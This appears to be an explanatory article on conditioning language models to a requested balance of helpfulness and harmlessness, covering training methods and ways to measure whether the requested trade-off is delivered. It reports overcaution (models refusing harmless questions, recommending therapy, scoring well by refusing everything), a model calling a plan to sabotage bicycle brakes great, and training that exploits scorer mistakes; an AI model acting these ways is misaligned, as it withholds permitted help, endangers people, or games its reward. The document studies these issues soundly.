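# Do conditioned language models deliver the requested balance of helpfulness and harmlessness?

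## What it means to condition a language model on a trade-off

A large language model is a program that continues text, one word fragment at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on people's judgements of its own answers. Most assistants trained this way have one fixed balance between doing what the user asks and avoiding harm. A *conditioned model* instead takes the balance as an input. The user states how much helpfulness and how much harmlessness they want, and the model's answers should change accordingly. The *base model* is the same model before developers trained it to respond to such requests.

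Conditioning is attractive because a homework service for children and a firm that hunts for security holes could reasonably want different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness from the same system. Checking whether they get the balance they ask for requires some agreement on what the two qualities are.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

In this field, "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" mostly mean what hired raters preferred. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set the pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by collecting two separate sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, such as helping to plan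 a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response, so that training could treat the other one as better.

The researchers deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and let the crowdworkers interpret them. A response is helpful to the extent that people who want a task done prefer it to the alternatives, and harmless to the extent that people looking for harm find less in it than in the alternatives. These judgements are noisy, and the researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The data are still widely used, though. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, report more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026.

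Under this definition, harmlessness can be very easy to achieve. Bai and colleagues thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on the provoking prompts. Some of their early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A better response to a harmful request would explain what is wrong with it and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. The data contained little guidance on how to do this, because the crowdworkers had always steered the conversation towards the worse response.

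How much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict depends on the prompt. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with different weightings of the two and published some of the answers. One user had accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended that nothing had happened. A model trained with a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness advised the user to apologise, listen and take responsibility. A model trained with equal weights gave essentially the same advice in a warmer tone. The two goals don't conflict on this prompt because the most useful answer is also harmless.

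Another user announced a plan to break an annoying acquaintance's bicycle brakes. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict here, because helping with the plan would be harmful. With 0.8 of the weight on helpfulness, a model trained with one existing method called it a great plan and suggested discreetly making the brakes less effective. A model trained with the method that Chen and colleagues propose, using the same weights, told the user not to do it, pointed out that it was illegal and suggested a calm conversation. The weights alone therefore do not determine how a model will respond.

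Many prompts fall somewhere in between, and a conditioned model's answers can vary most on these. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed game animals. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added a reminder about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

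Other pairs of qualities may hardly conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often two qualities favoured different responses in a dataset with human ratings. Helpfulness and correctness did so in fewer than 3% of response pairs, and training improved both at every weighting they tried. Helpfulness and brevity did so in 77%. A user needs a control only for qualities that often conflict, and helpfulness and harmlessness conflict often enough to need one.

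### How training puts a preference into a model

People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers build a substitute. A *reward model* is a language model with an extra output that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it to the human comparisons, so that the preferred response in each pair receives the higher number. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

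P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so raw reward scores have no natural zero.

A developer who wants to control two qualities usually needs two such scorers, and they can rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders. In an example from Tanwar and Atanasova, a reward model trained on harmlessness data scored an email request as a privacy violation and ranked the refusal higher, while one trained on helpfulness data ranked the informative reply higher. Bai and colleagues found a large effect across whole datasets. A scorer trained on only one of the two datasets did much worse than chance on the other, which means it tended to pick the response that the raters had rejected.

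*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a language model to imitate example responses. Developers show it a prompt x with a finished response y and adjust its parameters to make each fragment of y more probable. They do this by minimising −Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎), where π is the probability that the model assigns to fragment i given the prompt and all earlier fragments. This objective doesn't account for the quality of a response, so the model learns to imitate poor responses as faithfully as good ones.

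*Reinforcement learning* uses the reward model directly. The language model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Pushed too far, this produces text that exploits the scorer's mistakes, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r − β × KL(new model, starting model).

The *KL divergence* measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Bai and colleagues set β to only 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. They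 also found that, for much of training, the gain in reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence.

When each response has two scores, "better" also needs a definition. If three models have average helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0.9, 0.5), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.7), the second *dominates* the third because it scores higher on both qualities. Neither of the first two dominates the other. The *Pareto front* consists of the results that no other result dominates, where one quality can rise only if the other falls. A measured front depends on which models people have trained and measured, and a better training method may push it outwards.

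### Many models or one

The direct way to offer several balances is to train a separate model for each. For each balance, a developer picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and runs reinforcement learning on the combined reward w × r(helpfulness) + (1 − w) × r(harmlessness). Combining the scores into a weighted sum is called *linear scalarisation*. Every balance then requires its own training run and a stored copy of the model. Lee and colleagues covered eleven balances this way with a seven-billion-parameter model, which took 101.94 GPU hours. Their single conditioned model took 8.95 hours, and its front was as good or better.

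It takes less compute to train models at a few weights and use them to cover the weights in between than to train a model for each one. Tsoi and Dönmez tried this by either picking the nearest model or blending the parameters of the two neighbouring models. Both approaches helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained directly at the requested weight.

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the two strategies *alignment*, meaning optimisation towards one fixed preference, and *controllability*, meaning that behaviour varies systematically with the preference a user states. The computing time saved by controllability tends to obscure the need to show that the model really does respond this way. A developer with eleven separate models can measure each one before release and describe it by its results, whereas a conditioned model accepts a continuous range of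 requests, most of which nobody will have tested.

The basic recipe for building one needs only reward models and supervised fine-tuning:

1. Collect prompts with existing responses, and score every response for helpfulness and for harmlessness.
2. Write the two scores into the prompt, for instance as "helpful 0.9, harmless 0.4", ahead of the response that earned them.
3. Fine-tune the model on the result, so that it learns which kinds of response follow which scores.
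4. At the time of use, write the *wanted* scores in the same place and let the model continue.

The same hunting question might appear twice in the training data, once labeled with high helpfulness and paired with a plain list of animals, and once labeled with high harmlessness and paired with a refusal. Poor responses are also useful for training because their labels mark them as poor. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to several rewards at once. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes SteerLM, an earlier related method that uses attribute labels from 0 to 4, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) still includes a model trained in that style for comparison. Other conditioned models take weights or written rules instead of scores.

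The third step of the recipe is weak because fine-tuning rewards the model only for predicting the words of a stored response. No one scores a fresh response and compares the result with the number in the prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024) criticises the original SteerLM for not explicitly enforcing the attribute values on which it conditions. The reinforcement learning method of He and colleagues adds the missing comparison, with a penalty when the average rewards stray too far from the requested values. Without such a check, a developer can hope that the model has learned the connection between requested and obtained scores, but has no assurance about how strong it is. When Yang and colleagues tested the recipe on one quality at a time, the obtained scores rose with the requested scores, which is encouraging, although the two can rise together and still differ considerably at every point.

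### Two ways to miss

Someone sets a shower to strong flow at 40 degrees and gets strong flow at 35. Two different faults could make the water feel this way. The boiler may be too small to heat that much water, in which case no dial setting will help, and the person must accept a weaker flow or buy another boiler. Or the boiler may be adequate and the dial mislabelled, so that the 40 setting gives 35 and the 45 setting gives 40.

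A conditioned model can fail because it cannot produce the requested balance, or because it can but the particular request does not elicit it. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *GenCtrl*, using control theory. They separate *reachability*, whether any input produces the desired output, from *calibration*, whether the output follows the control as it should. They argue that work on controlling generative models tends to assume both without testing either, and in their experiments control was fragile and depended heavily on the model and task.

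There is evidence that a conditioned model can miss the requested balance either because it cannot produce that balance or because it responds to the request by the wrong amount. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew repeated responses from a model on prompts that raised only safety concerns. More than 30% of the responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and going from 16 to 64 responses per prompt did not raise the highest score. The first problem seems to apply here, at least for that model and those prompts. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) describes the second problem as miscalibration, meaning too much or too little change in the direction the user requested.

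Some notation keeps the two apart. Both scores run from 0 to 1, with higher always better and helpfulness always first.

- The *target* t = (t₁, t₂) is the pair of scores that the user wants.
- The *control setting* c is what the user actually gives the model, whether a pair of scores, a weight, a level tag or a written rule.
- The *achieved trade-off* a(c) = (a₁(c), a₂(c)) is the average helpfulness and harmlessness of the model's responses at that setting.

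In the basic recipe, users write the scores they want, t, into the prompt as the input c, but the c that produces those scores may be different from t. Suppose that the target is (0.8, 0.9), the user writes exactly those numbers, and the responses average a(c) = (0.6, 0.9). Helpfulness falls short by 0.2, but this measurement alone doesn't show whether the model can deliver the target. If writing (0.95, 0.9) instead brings the average to (0.8, 0.9), the model can deliver the balance and the user needed a different setting. If no setting reaches the target, and even picking the best of many responses from the base model does not, the user has probably asked for something this model cannot do.

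## Stating a request precisely enough to check

A user who writes "helpful 0.8, harmless 0.9" in the prompt is requesting specific scores, and anyone with the same two scorers can measure how far the responses are from them. Many conditioned models instead take importance weights, a tag for a safety level or a page of written rules. Some of these requests don't specify a result that a tester can compare the responses with.

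### Four forms of request

*Target scores* are the easiest form of request to check, but a user can ask for scores that no response could earn. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, where someone requests a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A few words may not be enough to summarise the play well, and a model that has learned to follow scores may then respond unpredictably.

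For this reason Wang and colleagues prefer *weights*, which state how much each quality matters. Their model takes a direction, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, and training pushes the responses as far in that direction as it can. Some response is always the best in a given direction, so every request is feasible. But a direction doesn't specify a result. If the responses are less helpful than the user hoped, the user can show at most that some other policy would have earned a higher weighted sum.

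*Level tags* select one of a few settings. *Safe Transformer* (2026) uses a single safety bit, while *MOSAIC* (2026) has a separate switch for each category of harm. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) uses tags for regional rules, one for US English and one for Chinese. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes three more modes from the magic-token work: constructive, unfiltered and refusing. A tester can check that the refusing mode refuses, or that responses are less harmful at a strict level than at a lenient one. But the tags don't specify how much less harmful they should be unless the developer publishes the scores that each level should produce, in which case the tags are names for target scores.

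Written safety rules can be far more specific. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow rules such as those of a game company that permits scenes with blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. Each response either breaks the rules or doesn't, so a tester can count the violations even though there is no target score. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) does this with 103 written specifications and 1,500 prompts, marking each specification "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

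The same response may be acceptable under one set of rules and forbidden under another, so an ordinary harmlessness scorer can't check whether a response meets the request. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a scorer that takes the rules as input. Its training data pairs each conversation with one set of rules that permits it and one that doesn't.

| Form | Example | What a tester can check | Size of a miss |
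|---|---|---|---|
| Target scores | Helpful 0.8, harmless 0.9 | Average scores | Difference in each score |
| Weights | 0.2 on helpfulness, 0.8 on harmlessness | Whether another policy has a higher weighted sum | Shortfall in the sum, if the best sum is known |
| Level tag | "Strict" | Order of the levels, or type of response | None, unless each level has published scores |
| Written rules | Blood allowed, severed limbs forbidden | Whether each response complies | Share of responses that break a rule |

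A count of violations doesn't show how to weigh them against helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues rate each response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, multiply the rating by +1 if the response follows the rules and by −1 if it doesn't, and call the average the "CoSA-Score". A refusal counts as zero. With the rules in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.264, and 0.8% of its responses were helpful but broke the rules. Fine-tuning on their data raised that share to 13.3%, but the score still rose to 0.361 because the share of helpful responses that followed the rules rose by more percentage points, from 32.8% to 55.7%. A user who meant the rules as a strict limit would probably prefer the model before fine-tuning, despite its lower score.

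### Why weights do not name a trade-off

Lee and colleagues write their weights into the prompt as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The percentages are the numbers by which training multiplied the two rewards, although they read like a description of the response. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, point out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may request weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and get behaviour they didn't intend.

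A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model has three possible responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do, and policies A, B and C each always give one of the three responses. Their scores, with helpfulness first, are:

- A: (0.9, 0.3)
- B: (0.6, 0.55)
- C: (0.3, 0.9)

Under linear scalarisation, with weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the weighted sums are 0.3 + 0.6w for A, 0.55 + 0.05w for B and 0.9 − 0.6w for C. C has the highest sum when w is below 0.5, and A has the highest when w is above it. At exactly 0.5, A and C tie at 0.6, while B has 0.575. B does not have the highest sum at any weight, although neither A nor C beats it on both scores.

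A user who raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.49 sees no change, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 triples helpfulness and cuts harmlessness to a third.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the geometry in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. On a chart of the two scores, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last available point. B sits in a dent, slightly inside the line that joins A and C, so the sliding line always passes B before it reaches the last point. Lu and colleagues think such dents are a serious problem in training language models, because average scores depend on a model's parameters in a highly non-linear way.

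The effect of the weights also depends on the units of the scores. If the developer switches to a harmlessness scorer whose numbers are twice as large, equal weights no longer produce a tie, even though the user's preferences and the responses haven't changed. C's sum is now 1.05 and A's is 0.75.

### Randomising and the KL penalty

Defenders of weighted sums can reply that B is a poor choice anyway if the model can randomise. Giving A half the time and C the other half averages (0.6, 0.6), which matches B on helpfulness and beats it on harmlessness. Varying the proportions gives every point on the line between A and C.

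*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the achievable averages form a convex shape (one without dents) whose corners are achieved by policies that don't randomise. With two objectives, mixing at most two such policies is enough to reach the best trade-off. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) had likewise built the full set of best trade-offs by mixing policies that are optimal for weighted sums of the objectives. Language models normally sample their words from a probability distribution, so randomising is not a big change for them.

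But the reply shows only that each trade-off on the front is best for some weight, and a user also needs to know which weight to ask for. In the example, every mixture of A and C has a weighted sum of 0.6 when w is 0.5, so that weight doesn't single out any one mixture. Any other weight selects either A or C alone. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) accepts this proof but objects that the user's weights can still give poor control over which policy training finds.

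Qiu and colleagues recommend *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. If the ideal is (0.9, 0.9) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 0.6 for A and C but only 0.35 for B, so this method selects B.

The KL penalty, which most developers use anyway, removes the tie in another way. It makes the best policy unique and lets it change smoothly with the weight. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, give the solution for a single choice among responses:

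new probability of y ∝ base probability of y × exp(weighted score of y / β).

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives the three responses equal probability and β is 0.1. At w = 0.5, the exponents are 6, 5.75 and 6, which give probabilities of about 36%, 28% and 36% and average scores of about (0.60, 0.59). At w = 0.6, the probabilities shift to about 57%, 26% and 17%, and the averages become (0.72, 0.47).

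The sudden jump is gone, but changing the weight by 0.1 has moved both averages by about 0.12. Changing it from 0.8 to 0.9 moves them only from (0.85, 0.35) to (0.87, 0.32). The averages depend just as much on the penalty β, which the user typically doesn't know. With β at 1 instead of 0.1, a weight of 0.6 gives (0.61, 0.57), because the stronger penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

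Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the result moves along the front as the weight changes. For a single choice, the speed is proportional to the variance of the difference between the two rewards, divided by β, times a factor that depends on the weight. The result therefore tends to move fastest where the model still produces both very helpful responses and very harmless ones. Once nearly all of its responses are of one type, increasing the weight further has little effect.

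They also trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts at evenly spaced weights on quality and factual faithfulness. The longest gap between neighbouring results was 5.89 times the shortest. When they instead chose weights by estimated distance along the front, this ratio fell to 2.93, though the estimates were noisy because each used only 64 prompts. The experiment didn't test helpfulness and harmlessness, but nothing in the derivation is specific to quality and faithfulness.

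### Giving percentages a definite meaning

"80% harmless, 20% helpful" becomes checkable once the developer states a convention for turning the percentages into a result. Different conventions lead to different results, even with the same three policies:

- *As weights*, without a KL penalty, the request selects C and gives (0.3, 0.9).
- *As target scores*, which is how He and colleagues treat a preference vector in training, it asks for (0.2, 0.8).
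- *As a position on the front*, an option that Jiang and colleagues offer, it asks for the point a fifth of the way from the harmless end to the helpful end. If the model may mix A and C, this is (0.42, 0.78).

A model that delivers (0.3, 0.9) therefore meets the request exactly under the first convention but misses it under the other two. The second convention also limits what a user can request, because its percentages must add up to 100. A user cannot ask for (0.8, 0.9) this way, even if the model could deliver it.

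The third convention requires the developer to measure the front first, and the answer will change if a better model moves the front. But it means the same thing to the user at every setting, since halfway always means halfway along the range of available results.

Kim and colleagues suggest avoiding numerical preferences for users who can't specify them. Their method selects a small set of policies such that, for every possible weighting, at least one comes close to the best weighted sum. The provider can then measure each policy and show users its scores and some example responses. Once a user picks a policy, a tester can check whether the model still delivers the measured result.

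### What an average can hide

Even a precise pair of target scores is ambiguous unless we know whether it applies to the average or to each response. If the target is (0.6, 0.6), an even mixture of A and C meets it on average, but every response misses it by 0.3 on both scores. Half of the users get a very helpful but fairly harmful response, and the other half get a very harmless but fairly unhelpful one.

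Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have two terms for this distinction. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that one can average the outcomes and then judge the average (*scalarised expected returns*), or judge each outcome and then average the judgements (*expected scalarised returns*). *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives medical treatment as a case for judging each outcome, because patients who must balance a cure against side effects care about their own result, not the average patient's.

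The two procedures lead to the same policies if the judgement is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can lead to very different ones. Suppose a user accepts a response only if it scores at least 0.5 on both qualities. B always meets this requirement, while the mixture of A and C never does, even though its average is better. Randomising therefore justifies weighted sums for users who care about averages, but this user would be right to want B.

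Averaging harm scores over prompts can hide unsafe responses, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They score harm as a cost and count a response as safe if its cost is zero or less. If a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets an average limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

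They found the same pattern in practice. One of their models had an average harm score below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Because it already met the limit, further training under that limit did not make it safer. Training that penalised every unsafe response, without letting extra safety in other responses offset the penalty, reduced the number of unsafe responses.

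Users sometimes want extreme responses. Most want full help with a harmless question and a refusal to help sabotage someone's brakes. A model that does this may have the same average helpfulness and harmlessness as one that partly helps with both. A useful request therefore specifies which prompts it covers, and sets separate targets for harmful and benign prompts if the user wants different behaviour on them.

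### Points and minimums

Suppose the target is (0.8, 0.9) and the responses average (0.8, 0.97). The model has missed by 0.07 if 0.9 was a *point* to hit, but it has not missed if 0.9 was a *minimum*. For a minimum m and an achieved score a, the miss is max(0, m − a), so only a shortfall counts.

A minimum suits harmlessness when the user has no reason to object to extra safety in itself, which is probably the usual case. For example, a homework service for children needs responses that are safe enough and, beyond that, as helpful as possible. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains models to maximise the average helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost for harm at or below a threshold d. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the method subtracts λ × (cost − d) from the reward. The multiplier λ acts as a weight on harmlessness, and the method adjusts it during training to try to meet the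 limit, so the user chooses d and doesn't have to guess the weight.

A point target makes more sense when a higher harmlessness score would mean that the model had ignored part of the request. A team that needs realistic examples of mildly abusive messages to train moderators can't use polite ones. The game company that has permitted violent scenes has a similar problem if the model keeps removing the violence. Point targets are also right for testing calibration, which checks whether a request for 0.7 produces 0.7. In ordinary use, though, counting extra harmlessness as a miss can penalise a model for being better than the user required. The helpfulness score will already reflect any helpfulness lost as a result.

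If a user sets only a minimum for harmlessness, a model can meet it by refusing everything. The user also needs to set a minimum for helpfulness or ask the model to maximise it.

The user also has to say whether the minimum applies to each response or to the average. *Safe RLHF* first required every response to be harmless, then relaxed this to an average because guaranteeing the safety of all possible responses was too difficult. A model can meet a minimum on average while many of its responses fall below it. In the earlier example with β at 0.1 and equal weights, average harmlessness was 0.59, which passes a minimum of 0.5, but about 36% of the responses were A, which has a harmlessness of 0.3. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds many such ways of stating a safety limit in use, with little analysis of how they relate to each other.

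A workable compromise is to limit how often a response may fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) goes a step further and asks for a stated probability that the trained model meets its limit, which *Safe RLHF* doesn't guarantee. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, express a set of written rules as two minimum probabilities:

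P(response is safe) ≥ 1 − ε, for every harmful prompt

P(response is safe and helpful) ≥ 1 − δ, for every benign prompt

ε and δ are the failure rates that the user will tolerate. Wu and colleagues train the rules into the model instead of supplying them with each request, but the two conditions would apply equally well to a conditioned model.

The words "every harmful prompt" make this much stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose a user tolerates 5% unsafe responses and 10% unhelpful ones. Wu and colleagues' largest model, with 14 billion parameters, would appear to meet both limits, since it averaged 2.99% unsafe responses across four safety tests and answered 90.4% of the prompts in a test of needless refusals. But on Fortress, a set of adversarial prompts and one of the four safety tests, 7.2% of its responses were unsafe, so at least some of those prompts must break the 5% limit.

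## Measuring the distance between request and result

Once a request has a definite target, its gap is the distance from the target to the achieved trade-off. One gap isn't enough to judge a model, because a model that averages (0.7, 0.8) whatever the user asks for will have no gap when the user asks for (0.7, 0.8). A tester therefore has to send many different requests and check whether the results change to match them.

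### Setting up the test

Researchers usually test a series of weightings. He and colleagues and Lee and colleagues each used eleven, shifting all the weight from one quality to the other in steps of 0.1. Because the weights always add up to 1, this series can't include a request for high levels of both qualities. If the model accepts target scores, the tester can instead use a two-dimensional grid, such as all sixteen combinations of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The model may be unable to achieve some of these combinations, and the tester should report those separately, because omitting them would hide requests that users are quite likely to make.

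The grid needs to cover rare combinations as thoroughly as common ones. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues point out that people often ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but seldom more formal and shorter. A test built from real chats would contain few of the rarer requests, so a model could fail most of them and still score well on average.

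The test itself takes five steps:

1. Choose prompts that the model has not seen in training, and use the same ones for every request, so that prompts don't account for differences between the results.
2. Generate several responses to each prompt at each request.
3. Score every response for helpfulness and harmlessness. Average the scores for each prompt, then average over the prompts.
4. Plot the achieved score against the requested score, with one chart for each quality. Perfect results lie on the diagonal.
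5. Estimate how much the results would change with a different sample of prompts.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, followed much the same procedure for personality traits. They requested seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, from three models at strengths of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale. Another language model scored the responses. They used ten questions to work out which control setting should produce each strength, and ten different questions to check those settings. On the model Qwen3-8B, the four requests for sycophancy produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

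Over all seven traits, the average error was 6.1 points for Llama, 6.2 for Qwen and 4.7 for Gemma. These averages are hard to interpret without the number of requests each one leaves out. Gemma's is the lowest, but it covers only 14 of 28 requests, because the other 14 appeared to be out of reach, while Llama's covers 22.

Plotting errors with their signs helps show whether a model consistently misses in one direction. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) describes a test in which three commercial models wrote passages of a requested length and reading difficulty. The lengths were off by 7% to 12% on average, but only 21% to 32% of the passages fell within the requested difficulty band. The difficulty errors followed a regular pattern across the requested levels. If a model reliably writes text that is too hard at one level,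 the user can compensate by requesting an easier one, which wouldn't work if the errors were random.

### How much of the gap is noise

Responses vary, so even a perfectly calibrated model will appear to miss the requested scores. Suppose the test uses so few prompts that each average score has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are normally distributed, a model with no real gap will appear to miss by about 0.04 on average for one quality, and by about 0.06 when the tester combines two qualities into one distance. A measured gap of that size is therefore not evidence of a fault.

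A common way to estimate the uncertainty is the *bootstrap*. The tester draws many new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result for each. Jin and colleagues drew 2,000 such sets. For Qwen's average error of 6.2 points, the 95% interval ran from 5.5 to 11.1. The interval extends much further above 6.2 than below it, probably because extra noise tends to make absolute errors larger.

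They resampled questions rather than individual responses because responses to the same question resemble each other. A hundred responses to ten questions therefore usually contain less information than one response to each of a hundred questions. Comparing two training methods also requires repeated runs, since one run may be lucky. Lee and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of each measure over five random seeds.

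### Measures for a single quality

Several statistics can summarise a plot of requested and achieved scores. The table compares Qwen's sycophancy results with those of three invented models that received the same requests.

| Model | Results for requests of 20, 40, 60, 80 | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Slope | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9, 37.1, 56.3, 80.5 | 1 | 0.999 | 1.11 | 3.6 |
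| Compressed | 50, 52, 54, 56 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 18 |
| Shifted | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Constant | 50, 50, 50, 50 | Undefined | Undefined | 0 | 20 |

*Rank correlation* measures whether higher requests produce higher results. One version, Kendall's tau, takes every pair of requests and computes

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores the size of the changes, so the compressed model gets a perfect score even though its results barely move. Tau can also penalize small errors too heavily. If requests of 60, 61 and 62 produce 62, 61 and 60, tau is −1, although no result is off by more than 2 points.

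The main measure of control that He and colleagues report is tau. On harmlessness and helpfulness, their model scored 1.00, compared with 0.91 for Rewards-in-Context, which writes the wanted scores into the prompt. They ranked the results by their angle on the chart from a fixed reference point, so two results in the same direction count as equal even if one is much better on both qualities. Their training method penalises the distance between the requested and obtained rewards, but their main comparison doesn't include that distance.

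A perfect tau is also much easier to get with few requests. Five results in random order will be perfectly sorted, forwards or backwards, 1.7% of the time. For eleven results, the probability is about one in 20 million. He and colleagues report a tau of 1.00 for separately trained models, but they had only five such models.

*Linear correlation* measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line. It doesn't matter which line, so the compressed and shifted models both score 1.

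The *slope* is the average change in the result for each unit of change in the request. It reveals the compressed model's error but not the shifted model's, because the shifted model has the ideal slope of 1 and still misses every target by 20. A slope of 1 is ideal only if request and result use the same scale. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares slopes for 35 style attributes and finds that its own control method produces a steeper slope for 29 of them. The control setting in that paper is not a requested score, so a steeper slope shows that the control is more responsive but does not show that it is more accurate.

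*Mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap between request and result, ignoring its sign. It is the only one of these measures that shows directly whether users get what they ask for. But the shifted model, which responds perfectly apart from a constant offset, and the constant model, which ignores the request, both have an error of 20. Changing the control setting can correct the shifted model but not the constant one. A tester therefore needs at least the slope and the error, and preferably the plot.

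### Measures for both qualities together

The simplest measure for two qualities is the *Euclidean error*, the straight-line distance between the target and the achieved trade-off:

gap = √((t₁ − a₁)² + (t₂ − a₂)²).

If the target for a quality is a minimum, the tester counts only how far the result falls below it. The distance also depends on how the tester converts raw scores to the scale from 0 to 1. Stretching the harmlessness scale makes every harmlessness error count for more, so the tester should publish the raw scores that correspond to 0 and 1.

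A tester can measure the distance from the request to the average response, or measure each response's distance from the request and average those distances. The two results can differ widely. In the earlier mixture of two extreme responses, the average met the target although every response missed it. Jin and colleagues measure the error of the average, while Chang and colleagues measure the error of each response, so their figures aren't comparable.

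*Hypervolume* is the most common measure in this field, but it doesn't use the requests. For two qualities, it is the total area covered by a set of rectangles, one for each result. Each rectangle has a fixed reference point as its bottom left corner and the result as its top right corner. If a model delivers (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9), and the reference point is (0, 0), the rectangles cover an area of 0.54, counting overlaps once.

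Now suppose the model swaps two results, so that a user who asks for (0.9, 0.3) gets (0.3, 0.9), and vice versa. Both users miss their target by 0.85, but the hypervolume is still 0.54 because the three results are the same. A high hypervolume shows that the model's results include good trade-offs, but not that a user can get the one they want.

The reference point can change the figure a lot. Moving it to (0.3, 0.3) reduces the area to 0.09, all of it from the middle result. He and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 9.26 for Rewards-in-Context on harmlessness and helpfulness, while Lee and colleagues measured 6.60. The two teams used different prompts and chose their reference points differently, so the numbers don't show that the method did worse in the later tests.

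de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested hypervolume on game-playing agents, some of which received no information about the user's preferences. In a multiplayer battle game, an agent without that information had a hypervolume of 1.33, while the conditioned agent had 0.37. An agent without it also won in Snake, though not in Tetris. These were not language models, but the problem comes from the definition of hypervolume and should apply to them too.

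de las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend a rank correlation for each objective instead. In Snake, these were 0.96, −0.16 and −0.66 for the conditioned agent's three rewards. The average is 0.05, which would suggest almost no control, when in fact the agent followed one weight closely and moved in the wrong direction on another. Helpfulness and harmlessness should likewise have separate figures.

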